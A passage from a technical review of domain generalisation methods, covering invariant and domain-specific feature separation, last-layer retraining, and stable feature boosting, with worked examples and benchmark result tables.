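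Lazzaretto and colleagues prove that the two parts add up to the true coefficients at every point in time if the split found in the history continues to hold. They also prove that ISD has a lower prediction error than using recent data alone. Their simulation used 6,000 historical observations, and the changing coefficients took new values in the period that followed. The constant part explained less variance than ordinary regression during the history but more afterwards. The adapted version also explained more variance than a regression on the recent window.

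ISD can fail in two ways. First, a coefficient may stay constant throughout the history and change later, for example when a hospital introduces a new treatment, and the historical data can't rule this out. Second, there may be no useful blocks. If the correlations between measurements change freely over time, the only block that works in every period is the whole set of inputs, so any change in the coefficients leaves ISD with no constant part.

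### Nonlinear mixtures

For images, the more relevant results allow the factors to combine in any smooth and invertible way. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) uses pairs of images instead of domain labels. The second image is an altered version of the first, for example with different colours. The paper calls the factors that stay the same "content" and those that may change "style".

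"Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style" proves that an encoder recovers the content as a block (all the content factors together, but not each one separately) if it gives an image and its augmented version the same features while making those features as varied as possible over the whole dataset. The first requirement excludes style, because any feature that depended on style would sometimes differ within a pair. The second prevents the encoder from discarding content. Content and style may be correlated, but every style factor must have some chance of changing within a pair.

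Choosing alterations that meet these conditions is hard. The researchers trained encoders with different alterations on computer-generated images of seven types of object, then tried to identify the object from the features. With small random crops alone, a linear classifier was right 14% of the time, which is chance. The encoder had matched the pairs by background colour and kept almost nothing else. When the researchers also distorted the colours, accuracy rose to 100%. The cropped images therefore still contained enough information to identify the object, but the encoder did not learn to keep it when an easier clue was available.

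The assumption most likely to fail is that the alterations cover every unwanted factor. Developers can imitate changes in colour or position, but they can't imitate a trace of image processing that they don't know about, so it would count as content.

Kong, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation*, use domain labels but no pairs. In their model, some factors have the same marginal distribution in every domain, the distributions of the rest change, and all factors are independent within each domain. If n factors change, 2n + 1 sufficiently different domains are enough to recover each of them separately, up to their order and a possibly nonlinear rescaling. The number is this high because each factor's distribution has to vary in two ways, such as in its mean and its variance. If the domains also meet a further condition that they differ enough, the invariant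 factors can be recovered as a block.

In a simulation with two changing factors, the theorem requires five domains. The scores below are 1 for perfect recovery.

| Number of domains | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing factors | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Invariant block | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Recovery improved steadily with more domains but was still imperfect with the five that the theorem requires. For real images, Kong and colleagues assumed four changing factors. The theorem then requires nine domains, but the two image collections they used, PACS and Office-Home, have only four each.

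Their method, which is for domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation, still scored 93.5% on PACS, compared with 91.3% for the best earlier method. But a loss that makes predictions on the unlabelled target images more confident raised accuracy from 82.1% to 92.0%, and the losses meant to produce the split added only the remaining 1.5 points.

### Can the domain-specific part be recovered too?

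A method that keeps the domain-specific part needs to know that this part is clean as well. This is harder to guarantee. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, study a linear mixture of causal features, which they use to predict the outcome, and style features, whose variances differ between domains. The causal features have the same covariance in every domain. If an encoder makes the changing part of the style covariance diagonal in all domains, they prove that its output is

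reordered and rescaled style + B · causal features + noise.

The matrix B describes leakage, and the theorem doesn't require it to be zero. Suppose again that c has a variance of 1 in both hospitals and is uncorrelated with s, which has a variance of 1 in hospital A and 4 in hospital B. The variance of s + 0.5c is then 1.25 in hospital A and 4.25 in hospital B. It rises by 3, as the variance of s does, so the change between domains can't distinguish style alone from style mixed with causal information. ISR-Cov avoids this problem when recovering c, because adding any amount of s to c would make its variance change between hospitals.

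Jiang and colleagues give a sufficient condition for B to be zero. Within each domain, the true style and the encoder's output must each have the same average for every class. The class averages of the causal features must also differ in enough directions to cover the whole causal part. If c averages 1 in ill patients and −1 in healthy ones, the average of s + 0.5c differs by 1 between the classes, so the condition rules out an encoder that outputs s + 0.5c.

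The first requirement is the most likely to fail. A spurious feature usually misleads a model because its average differs between classes in the training domains, as colour does in Coloured MNIST. This requirement therefore excludes many of the cases invariant methods are designed for. The second requirement is also demanding. With two classes whose causal averages are the same in every domain, it can rule out leakage in only one direction.

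Even without leakage, the theorem recovers separate style features only if their variances change in different proportions. If the variances of brightness and contrast both double from one hospital to the next, and also change by the same factor as each other between all other hospitals, the data determine the pair only as a block.

The LADDER method trains a separate classifier for each training domain, using only the causal part. For a new domain, it compares the distribution of the style part in unlabelled data with those in the training domains, and gives more weight to the classifiers from similar domains. No part of the network changes at this stage.

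On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, LADDER scored 61.7%, compared with 42.3% for ordinary training and 44.4% for the same classifiers with equal weights. On satellite images, LADDER scored 50.2%, ordinary training 46.7% and equal weights 49.7%, so weighting by style added only half a point. The wildlife result is good evidence that the style part helps to find similar domains, but not that LADDER fully separates style from causal information. A style part that contained some causal information could also help to match similar cameras, and LADDER trains its encoders with domain classifiers and a correlation penalty, not with the exact diagonalisation that the theorem assumes.

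## Must domain information be removed, or is it enough that the classifier ignores it?

Features can identify the domain perfectly without causing errors, as long as the classifier does not use that information. Removing the information means changing the representation until no probe can predict the domain from it. Ignoring it requires only a suitable classifier, so developers may not need to separate invariant from domain-specific features cleanly.

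### A drawing with two axes

Suppose an encoder gives each patient two numbers, which we plot as a point. The horizontal coordinate is −3 for every patient in hospital A and 3 for every patient in hospital B. The vertical coordinate averages 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones in both hospitals. The points form two columns, with ill patients towards the top of each. A vertical line between the columns separates the hospitals perfectly. A horizontal line at height zero separates ill from healthy patients equally well in both hospitals, and shifting a column left or right would not move any point across that line.

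A linear classifier computes a score w·z + b from the features z. If changing hospitals adds a vector s to every patient's features, the score changes by w·s, which is zero when w and s are perpendicular. Otherwise the change depends on the cosine of the angle between them. If w has length 1 and the hospitals are 6 units apart, a cosine of 0.05 changes the score by 0.3. A cosine of 0.5 changes it by 3, which is more than the difference between the average scores of ill and healthy patients.

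In the drawing, the classifier's score is class-conditionally invariant, but the features are not. The classifier can flag more patients in B, where more are ill, so it avoids the errors that marginal invariance would cause.

### Contrastive pre-training keeps the domains apart

The main evidence that real networks can work this way comes from *Connect, Not Collapse* (2022), in which Shen, Jones and colleagues studied domain adaptation with contrastive pre-training. This method needs no labels. It trains an encoder to give two altered versions of an image similar features and unrelated images different ones. They pre-trained a network on images from both domains, then trained it on labelled source images, without any step to align the domains.

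The table compares contrastive pre-training with DANN and with SENTRY, which trains on the model's own predictions for target images. For every other method than contrastive pre-training, it shows the better result from two sets of alterations.

| Target accuracy (%) | DomainNet | Living-17 | Entity-30 | STL-10 to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 37.7 | 63.3 | 52.7 | 57.4 |
| DANN | **45.8** | 71.3 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
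| SENTRY | 31.6 | **75.5** | 58.9 | 53.8 |
| Contrastive pre-training | 44.9 | 75.1 | **62.0** | **75.4** |

Contrastive pre-training was best or within a point of the best on every dataset, although an earlier adversarial method had reached 75.3% on the last task.

Shen and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell apart images of the same class from different domains, such as clock photos and clock sketches. On DomainNet, these classifiers were wrong 8% of the time with contrastive features and 14% of the time with DANN's. The domains were therefore easier to tell apart in the contrastive features, yet the two methods predicted the class about equally well, so extra domain information need not reduce accuracy. The comparison does not test complete removal, because guessing would be wrong 50% of the time and DANN's features therefore also kept plenty of domain information.

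### Four images

Shen and colleagues explain the result with four images: a clock sketch, a butterfly sketch, a clock photo and a butterfly photo. Only the sketches have labels. Apart from a constant, the encoder can learn three patterns:

| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | + | + | − | − |
| Class | + | − | + | − |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + |

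The class and mixed patterns are identical on sketches but opposite on photos, so labelled sketches can't show which one a classifier should use.

The alterations used in pre-training can determine this. A tight crop can make a clock look like a butterfly, and removing colour can make a photo look like a sketch. Suppose an alteration changes neither class nor domain with probability 0.5, only the domain with probability 0.2, only the class with probability 0.2, and both with probability 0.1. The class pattern keeps its sign with probability 0.7, because it flips only when the class changes. The domain pattern also keeps its sign with probability 0.7, because it flips only when the domain changes. The mixed pattern keeps its sign with probability 0.6, because it flips when exactly one of them changes.

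An encoder with three features uses one for the constant and the other two for the patterns that survive best, which here are domain and class. The four images then form a rectangle, with domain on one axis and class on the other. The domain feature is the same for both sketches, so a classifier trained on them uses only the class feature and classifies both photos correctly.

Now suppose the four probabilities are 0.5, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.15. The domain pattern survives with probability 0.75, the mixed pattern with 0.65 and the class pattern with 0.6. The encoder drops the class pattern, and a classifier trained on sketches misclassifies both photos.

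The condition for success is that changing only the domain and changing only the class are each more likely than changing both, and less likely than changing neither. Shen and colleagues extend the result to many classes, with n images per class and domain. For large n, the target error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, even though a linear classifier can still identify the domain. They call this model highly stylised and note that contrastive pre-training does not do well on iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs.

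### Removing the images that connect the domains

To test the explanation, Shen and colleagues trained classifiers to tell altered images apart, and used the classifiers' errors to estimate how easily alterations turn one kind of image into another. The estimates met the condition on both datasets they checked. Across 12 pairs of DomainNet domains, a formula based on the estimates explained 78% of the variation in contrastive pre-training's accuracy, after adjusting for the difficulty of each target. The same approach explained an average of 21% for the other methods. The evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because there were only 12 pairs and the formula had two fitted parameters.

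In a more direct test on Living-17, the researchers trained a domain classifier and pre-trained only on the images it was most confident about. This removed the ambiguous images that connect the domains. Target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than with random subsets of the same size. Pre-training on the images the classifier was least confident about did not cause this drop. So the method needs some overlap between the altered images of the two domains, even though its features keep the domains apart.

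### How perpendicular are class and domain?

Shen and colleagues also compared the weights of linear classifiers for class and domain on the contrastive features. The cosine similarity was below 0.02 on average, so the two sets of weights were almost perpendicular. Hu and colleagues, whose ExtraCare method separates the two kinds of information by projection, repeated the check on OCHIN health records. They used an encoder trained only to predict outcomes and sampled 10,000 patients from each domain. The cosine similarity was 0.050 for diagnoses and 0.038 for heart failure.

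These values suggest that class and domain directions are unrelated, but not that training has separated them. Two random directions in a 256-dimensional space already have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05.

Making a classifier's weights perpendicular to a domain probe's also does not guarantee that the classifier ignores the domain, because the probe's weights need not point in the direction in which the domains differ. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 within each hospital, and the hospital averages differ by 1 on the first feature and 0.8 on the second. The best linear domain probe uses only the first feature, since the second adds no information about the hospital once the first is known. A disease classifier that uses only the second feature has weights perpendicular to the probe's, yet its average score differs by 0.8 between hospitals.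 Comparing the classifier's scores for patients of the same class across hospitals would reveal this difference.

The check also covers only linear classifiers, and one with hidden layers could still combine class and domain information. Even when Shen and colleagues trained linear classifiers separately on source and target, their cosine similarity was only 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet. A source classifier that ignores the domain direction may therefore not be the best one for the target.

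### Does only the last layer need to change?

If ordinary training (ERM) already produces good features, developers could leave the encoder alone and change only the final classifier. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, tested this on standard benchmarks. They trained a network by ERM on the training domains, froze its features, and fitted a new linear classifier using labelled data from every domain, including the test domain. On other examples from the test domain, accuracy was about 10 to 15 points higher than that of the best existing methods, which had no labelled test-domain data, and usually close to that of a whole network trained on all the domains. Features taken from the network before it was trained on these domains gave worse results, so the large number of features alone does not explain the success.

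The experiment shows that the features contained enough information, but not how to find the right classifier without labels from the new domain. For that, Rosenfeld and colleagues propose domain-adjusted regression (DARE). It rescales the features in each domain so that they have a variance of 1 and no correlations, then fits one linear classifier to all the domains. If Cᵢ is the covariance matrix in domain i and β holds the classifier's weights, the problem is to

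minimise Σᵢ average loss(β·Cᵢ^(−1/2)z, y),
such that the average features of each domain give every class the same probability.

Suppose hospital B's scanner doubles the spread of a feature relative to hospital A. Dividing the feature by its standard deviation in each hospital lets the same weight work in both, so DARE can keep a feature that an invariance penalty might discard. For a new domain, DARE uses the average of the adjustments from the training domains. It also constrains the classifier, because the new domain's average features aren't known in advance.

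However, the constraint can remove useful information when prevalence differs. In the drawing, the vertical coordinate averages −0.6 in A, where 20% of patients are ill, and 0 in B, where half are. If this were the only feature, only a weight of zero would satisfy the constraint in A. The practical version reduces the problem by using a penalty instead of a strict constraint.

With the same frozen features, DARE had a higher average accuracy than an ordinary linear classifier on Office-Home (69.2% versus 66.0%) and DomainNet (42.4% versus 40.1%). It was one point better on PACS and 0.2 points worse on VLCS, another image benchmark. These differences are much smaller than the gain of 10 to 15 points possible with labels from the test domain, so finding the right classifier remains the hard part.

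### Retraining on balanced data

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) reached a similar conclusion about known spurious features. They trained networks on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the type of bird. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4%, but it was 94% when the same birds were shown on a plain grey background. The networks had learned to recognise the birds, and the backgrounds caused the errors.

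They fix this by discarding the last layer and training a new one on a small dataset in which every combination of class and spurious attribute is equally common.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | New last layer | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | **92.9** | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | **88.9** |
| MNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | **77.7** |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6 | **70.1** | 69.9 |

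Retraining one layer gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network, with much less computation. Average accuracy fell, for example from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds. Developers also need to know the spurious attribute and have examples of every combination of class and attribute, which they don't have for an unseen domain.

The network's features are not always good enough for last-layer retraining to work. Kirichenko and colleagues stacked a simple digit above a photo of a car or truck. When the digit always matched the label, the network did not learn the vehicles well enough for a new last layer to succeed. On medical images, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that last-layer retraining could improve results for the worst-performing group but remained susceptible to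 spurious features.

Earlier layers of a network may hold features that generalise better than those in the last layer. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, fitted linear classifiers to different layers of frozen networks, using only the original training data. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 56% with the last layer of features and 82% with the best earlier layer. However, they needed labelled data from the shifted distribution to choose the layer. When they also fitted the classifiers on such data, vision transformers gained little from using earlier layers or did slightly worse.

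### Tests in large pre-trained models

Newer work finds a similar but incomplete separation in large pre-trained models. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) study what features must look like for linear classifiers to work on unseen combinations, such as the butterfly photo in the four-image example when a classifier has trained on the other three. They prove that, for concepts with two values, the features must be a sum of separate parts, and the directions in which different concepts vary must be perpendicular. The proof assumes that the classifiers give the same predictions whichever permitted set of combinations they train on, a condition that real models meet only approximately.

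In CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of image models, the average cosine between directions for different concepts was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Sums of separate parts explained only 40% to 60% of the variation in the relevant features. Models that fitted the pattern better also did better on unseen combinations. These directions are better evidence of separation than the probe weights above because they measure how the features themselves change.

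In these models too, an intermediate layer can be a better starting point than the last one. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) examined a vision transformer pre-trained on a large image collection. The model's final features worked well on data close to the training distribution, but intermediate layers became increasingly useful as the data moved further from that distribution.

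Networks pre-trained to approximate physical simulations provide a counter-example. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) reports that refitting only the output was not enough when the geometry changed. Adding small trainable modules to the frozen network gave an error of 0.0412, close to the 0.0387 from retraining the whole network. The pre-trained features were useful, but the network had to transform them first.

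### When ignoring is not enough

A new hospital can differ from the training hospitals in a direction in which they did not differ from each other. Suppose a third hospital's scanner lowers everyone's vertical coordinate by 2. Ill patients there average −1, as healthy patients did in A and B, so the classifier misses most of them. Removing the horizontal coordinate would not help, because the classifier already ignores it. Similarly, the guarantee for DARE holds for any change in the average along directions in which the training averages varied, but only for limited changes in new directions.

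A later user may also retrain the classifier. Suppose the vertical coordinate has a variance of 1 within each class, and the user fits a logistic regression to equal numbers of patients from A and B. Knowing the hospital helps to predict illness, so the model gives weight to the horizontal coordinate:

log-odds of illness = 2 × vertical + 0.23 × (horizontal − 3).

At a new hospital where the horizontal coordinate is −9 and half the patients are ill, an ill patient with a vertical coordinate of 1 gets a predicted risk of 32%, but the correct figure is 88%. If the encoder had output only the vertical coordinate, the retrained model would have predicted 80%.

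This risk is greatest for models whose features many people reuse, such as large tissue-image models. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) found that the hospital information in their features can harm classifiers trained on unbalanced data. Some classifiers can't ignore this information at all. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, compares images by their distance in feature space, which usually includes the domain direction. De Jong and colleagues found that when such classifiers made errors, the misleading neighbours came disproportionately from the same medical centre as the image. For one model, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre, compared with the 20% expected if the centre made no difference.

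Removing domain information before release is therefore more attractive for shared models. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports that further training raised one tissue model's robustness index from 0.47 to 0.84. But *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes an evaluation of 20 such models in which correcting both the images and the features did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between centres.

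Domain information that has been removed may return if later users retrain the encoder along with the classifier. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) started from a model whose features were stable across domains, then retrained either the whole model or only its later layers with an ordinary loss. Both versions did worse on every dataset than the paper's own method, which kept the features frozen.

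## When does the domain-specific part help prediction?

Features that vary between domains can still help to predict the outcome. In the test domain of Coloured MNIST, digit shape alone gives at most 75% accuracy, but reversing the colour rule from training would give 90%. A method that discards colour loses these 15 points, while one that applies the training colour rule in the test domain is right only 10% of the time.

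The loss also occurs in real data. ExtraCare identified fewer of the patients' actual diagnoses when its developers masked the domain-specific part. Nguyen and colleagues point out that strict invariance discards useful features that only some domains share. *GRIT* (2025) notes that removing spurious features can lower accuracy in the training domain, and that predictive invariance does not eliminate this trade-off.

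### A ceiling for invariant features

*Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* states this loss as a theorem. Suppose some stable features have predictive invariance, and the rest of the input adds information about the outcome in every domain. Then, in each domain, the best predictor that uses the whole input leaves less uncertainty about the outcome than the best predictor that uses only the stable features.

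In Coloured MNIST, the digit alone leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the label. Adding colour reduces this to 0.40 bits, whether colour matches 90% of labels or only 10%, because a colour that is usually wrong is still equally informative. But the best predictor differs between the two cases. The theorem compares the stable features with each domain's own best predictor, which developers can't train without labels from that domain. It therefore shows how much information invariant methods discard, but not that a model trained elsewhere could use it.

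### Masking parts of the input during training

The same paper proposes MaskGen, a method for segmentation, which means marking the organs or tumours in a three-dimensional scan. A frozen network, trained on synthetic scans, computes features that change little between scanners. MaskGen gives a second network both these stable features and the original image. Since the stable features come from the image, they add no new information, but they represent the image's content in a form that is less sensitive to the scanner.

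The second network tends to rely on the image when trained in the ordinary way, because the image predicts the labels well in the training domain. MaskGen therefore sets each input channel to zero at random during training, for example half of the time. In some training steps, the network has to predict the labels from the stable features without the image.

A second theorem supports this for a simplified version that masks either the whole image or all the stable features. Under some further conditions, training can't settle on a network that ignores the stable features, because using them would reduce the loss whenever the image is masked. The paper concludes that the stable features guarantee a minimum level of performance. The proof doesn't establish this, since a network that uses both inputs can still make errors if the image becomes misleading.

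The table gives validation results as Dice scores, which measure the overlap between the predicted and true regions from 0 to 100.

| Shift | Stable features only | Both, no masking | Both, 50% masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs, CT to MRI | 64.4 | 65.1 | **66.6** |
| Brain tumours, new type of MRI | 41.3 | 41.7 | **47.2** |
| Brain arteries, CT to MRI | **51.7** | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| Heart, moderate to severe disease | 62.5 | 61.7 | **63.5** |
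| Abdominal MRI, new imaging phase | 54.7 | 51.8 | **60.6** |
| Prostate, new hospitals | 83.7 | 84.5 | **87.2** |

Without masking, adding the image helped in three cases and hurt in the other three. With masking, it helped in five of the six. So the image contains useful information that the stable features lack, but the network has to learn not to depend on it.

On the test data, MaskGen averaged 59.7 across the six datasets, while a network trained on the image alone averaged 48.8. Adding random masking inside the image-only network's layers raised its average to 54.0, so almost half of MaskGen's gain did not require stable features. MaskGen's advantage was largest when labels were scarce. With five labelled patients for abdominal organs, it scored 53.4, compared with 5.4 for the image-only network and 37.8 for the best other method.

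### mDSDI: practising on held-out domains

Bui, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization*, use the example of telling dogs from fish in photos and sketches. A house or an ocean in the background is a useful clue in photos, but sketches have no background, so an invariant representation would discard that clue. They prove that, in a training domain with such clues, the invariant part contains less information about the label than the full representation does. Like the ceiling above, this result does not show that the clues will work in a new domain.

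Their method, mDSDI, has two encoders. The first learns an invariant part by adversarial training, as in DANN, and the second learns a domain-specific part from which a classifier can identify the domain. A penalty on the covariance between the two parts discourages only linear overlap. The label classifier uses both parts during training and in new domains.

The domain-specific part also goes through meta-learning, which imitates the move to a new domain:

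1. Hold out one training domain.
2. Take a trial gradient step on the other domains, changing only the domain-specific encoder and the label classifier.
3. Measure the loss on the held-out domain after this step.
4. Return to the original parameters and update them so that this loss would be lower.

With w for these parameters, f for the label loss and η for the step size, the problem is to

minimise f(w − η∇f(w, other domains), held-out domain).

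The method holds out each training domain in turn. The invariant encoder does not change in these steps, because Bui and colleagues expect its features to work in new domains without adaptation.

They tested each component on a version of MNIST with coloured backgrounds. In each of three training domains, every digit had its own background colour.

| Version of the method | Accuracy on the new domain (%) |
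|---|---|
| Invariant part only | 65.7 |
| Domain-specific part only | 70.7 |
| Domain-specific part only, with meta-learning | 75.3 |
| Both parts, meta-learning on the invariant part only | 79.0 |
| Both parts, no meta-learning | 80.4 |
| Both parts, no covariance penalty | 81.4 |
| Both parts, meta-learning on both | 82.1 |
| Full method | **89.7** |

Both parts together did much better than either alone, and meta-learning helped most when applied only to the domain-specific part. But the researchers designed the test so that background colour would be useful. In the new domain, each digit had the same background colour as in one of the training domains, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the background colours are misleading.

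In standard Coloured MNIST, where colour is misleading, mDSDI averaged 52.2% and ordinary training 51.5%. Across seven benchmarks, mDSDI averaged 67.9%, compared with 66.6% for ordinary training and 67.5% for CORAL, which only matches features. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theorem for when domain-specific features hurt.

### INSURE: keeping whatever predicts the class

*INSURE* (Yu, Tseng and colleagues, 2023) sorts features by whether they vary with the domain and whether they carry information about the class. Most invariant methods keep only the informative features that do not vary with the domain. INSURE also keeps the informative features that do vary, then separates out the rest and discards them before prediction.

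A mask of zeros and ones makes the split. If the features are (2, 5, 1) and the mask is (1, 0, 1), the kept part is (2, 0, 1) and the discarded part is (0, 5, 0). The two parts always add up to the original features, so no reconstruction loss is necessary. Training learns the mask along with the rest of the network, using losses that

- make the kept part predict the class as well as all the features do;
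- make the discarded part predict the domain as well as all the features do;
- penalise any change in the predicted class when the discarded part of one image is added to the kept part of another;
- keep the number of ones in the mask small.

The third loss, called purification in the paper, pushes class information out of the discarded part. If the discarded part of a dog photo could turn a horse into a dog, it would still contain information about dogs.

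INSURE averaged 65.6% on four image benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for mDSDI and 59.9% for ordinary training. Some of this gain comes from averaging the network's weights during training, which INSURE does in addition to splitting the features. SWAD, which averages weights but does not split the features, reached 63.8%. The ablation on PACS is better evidence for INSURE's own losses. Accuracy was 86.8% with the mask and only the basic losses, and 89.3% with the mask and all the losses. With two encoders instead of the mask, it was 86.9%.

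INSURE does not protect against a feature whose relationship to the class reverses in a new domain. Colour in Coloured MNIST varies with the domain and carries class information, so training with INSURE's losses would tend to keep it. Yu and colleagues judge a feature by whether it was informative in training, but accuracy in a new domain depends on whether the feature still predicts the class in the same way there.

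### Stable feature boosting: relearning the rule in the new domain

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to relearn the rule without labels from the new domain. The method, stable feature boosting (SFB), trains a stable predictor on features with predictive invariance and a separate predictor on the unstable ones. In the new domain, the stable predictor's outputs serve as pseudo-labels for retraining the unstable predictor. SFB can't be used until unlabelled data from the new domain are available.

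The method makes three assumptions:

- The stable features have the same relation to the outcome in the new domain as in training.
- They carry at least some information about the outcome there.
- Within each class in a domain, the stable and unstable features are independent.

The last assumption allows the unstable predictor to become more accurate than the labels it learns from. Suppose that shape matches the label for 75% of images in the new domain and colour for 10%, and that the two classes are equally common. The stable predictor gives each image a 75% or 25% probability of being positive, and SFB draws a pseudo-label with that probability. A pseudo-label is then correct with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Among images of the colour that indicated "positive" in training, only 10% are now truly positive, but 40% have a positive pseudo-label:

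0.1 × 0.625 + 0.9 × 0.375 = 0.40.

Independence means that the errors in the pseudo-labels do not depend on colour once we know the true label, so we can undo their effect. If ε₀ and ε₁ are the pseudo-labels' accuracies on negative and positive examples, then

true probability = (pseudo-label probability + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

Here this gives (0.40 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.10, which is correct. SFB estimates the two accuracies from the stable predictor's probabilities, so those probabilities must be well calibrated. For example, of the images it gives a 75% probability of being positive, 75% should be positive. A weaker stable predictor still works in theory, but needs more unlabelled data.

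SFB then combines the two predictions:

combined odds = stable odds × unstable odds / overall odds of the outcome.

If the two outcomes are equally likely overall, the overall odds are 1. Predictions of 0.7 and 0.8 have odds of 7/3 and 4, so the combined odds are 28/3 and the probability is about 0.90. The combined probability is higher than either prediction because two independent pieces of evidence agree. If only 20% of patients were ill, the same two predictions would combine to 0.97. Each prediction already takes the low prevalence into account, so the rule divides by the overall odds to avoid counting it twice.

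### How well stable feature boosting works

The next table shows accuracy on Coloured MNIST as the relation between colour and label changes. The third method trains all layers of an IRM model on that model's own pseudo-labels, without SFB's corrections.

| Share of test images whose colour matches the label | 100% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 97.5 | 88.5 | 52.5 | 16.4 | 7.6 |
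| IRM | 70.6 | 70.3 | **69.9** | 69.6 | 69.4 |
| IRM with pseudo-labels | 99.6 | 89.4 | 63.5 | 87.2 | 98.2 |
| SFB | **100.0** | **90.5** | 69.2 | **88.7** | **98.9** |

SFB was close to the best possible accuracy at both extremes and lost little accuracy when colour carried no information. Ordinary pseudo-labelling did nearly as well at the extremes, but at 50% it was 6 points worse than IRM without adaptation. So the corrections mattered most where the unstable feature carried little information. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the training settings using labelled data from the test domain.

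On PACS, they chose settings without such labels. Adaptation raised average accuracy from 78.8% to 81.2% and helped in all four domains. Ordinary training scored 78.0%. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from five hospitals, SFB, IRM and ordinary training all scored about 90%. Eastwood and colleagues say SFB should help only where enforcing stability improves results. In the MaskGen paper's own comparison, SFB did worse than MaskGen on five of the six segmentation datasets, even though MaskGen uses no data from the new domain.

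### When the independence assumption fails

If the stable and unstable features are not independent within each class, unlabelled data may not determine the new rule. Suppose two independent features each occur in half of patients, and half of those with the first feature are ill. In one hospital, the disease occurs only in patients who have both features, and in another, only in those who have the first but not the second. The unlabelled data and the stable predictor are identical in the two hospitals, but among patients with the first feature, the second indicates illness in one hospital and health in the other. SFB would find no link between the second feature and the pseudo-labels, so it would fall back on the stable prediction.

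Overlap between the two parts is more dangerous. Suppose the stable predictor gives half of patients a risk of 70% and the rest a risk of 30%. Suppose also that a copy of the stable feature ends up in the unstable part. The pseudo-labels are then correct with probability 0.58, and the correction turns 0.7 into (0.7 + 0.58 − 1)/0.16 = 1.75. SFB caps this at 1, so it predicts illness with certainty for patients whose real risk is 70%. A training penalty discourages such overlap, but exact independence is difficult to enforce.

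In one simulation, SFB scored 88.6%, close to the best possible 90%, even though the raw inputs violated the assumption. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the method may tolerate violations, but this result is weak evidence for that. The unstable input was a noisy copy of the label, flipped whenever the stable input was 1, so a network that receives both inputs can undo the flip and produce a feature that satisfies the assumption exactly. The gains on PACS, where nobody knows whether the assumption holds, are more encouraging.

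### When the best classifier depends on the domain

Zhu and colleagues study how much a model gains under posterior drift if it also receives a description of the domain, such as a reader's age or a sample of a reviewer's other reviews. Their domain-informed ERM minimises the ordinary average loss over predictors f(x, m), where x is the input and m is the description.

The blood marker indicates higher risk in hospital A and lower risk in hospital B, so knowing the hospital can improve prediction. In the pooled data, the risk is below 50% with or without the marker, so a classifier that uses only the marker does best by predicting that everyone is healthy, which is wrong for 35% of patients. A classifier that also uses the hospital predicts illness for patients in B without the marker, whose risk is 80%, and is wrong for 20% of all patients.

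Zhu and colleagues prove that the reduction in error is at most the share of cases where the two best classifiers disagree. Here the classifiers disagree on a quarter of patients, so the reduction is at most 25 points. They also prove a lower bound, which is the same share weighted by the informed classifier's margin, the gap between the probabilities of its first and second choices. The margin for these patients is 80% − 20% = 60 points, so the lower bound is 15 points, which equals the actual reduction.

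A second bound defines posterior drift by two numbers, γ and ε. The margin is always at least γ, and two domains drawn at random for the same input require different predictions with probability at least ε. The gain is then at least γε/2. In the example, γ is 0.4 (the margin for patients in A with the marker, whose risk is 30%) and ε is 0.25, so the guaranteed gain is 5 points. Any method that ignores the domain, invariant or not, falls short of the best possible accuracy by at least this much. A third result applies the same reasoning to an incomplete description of the domain, which can leave accuracy far below what full knowledge of the domain would allow.

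If the same classifier is best in every domain, a description of the domain can't reduce the lowest possible error, but it can still help a model that is too simple to learn that classifier.

| Accuracy (%) | ERM | Domain-informed ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, whole language model trained | 49.1 | **90.5** |
| Sentiment, small network on frozen features | 55.1 | **78.5** |
| Sentiment, linear classifier on frozen features | 45.9 | **46.4** |
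| Star ratings of Amazon reviews | 72.2 | **73.4** |
| PACS, small DINOv2 image model | 87.6 | **89.0** |
| PACS, large DINOv2 image model | 96.1 | **96.3** |

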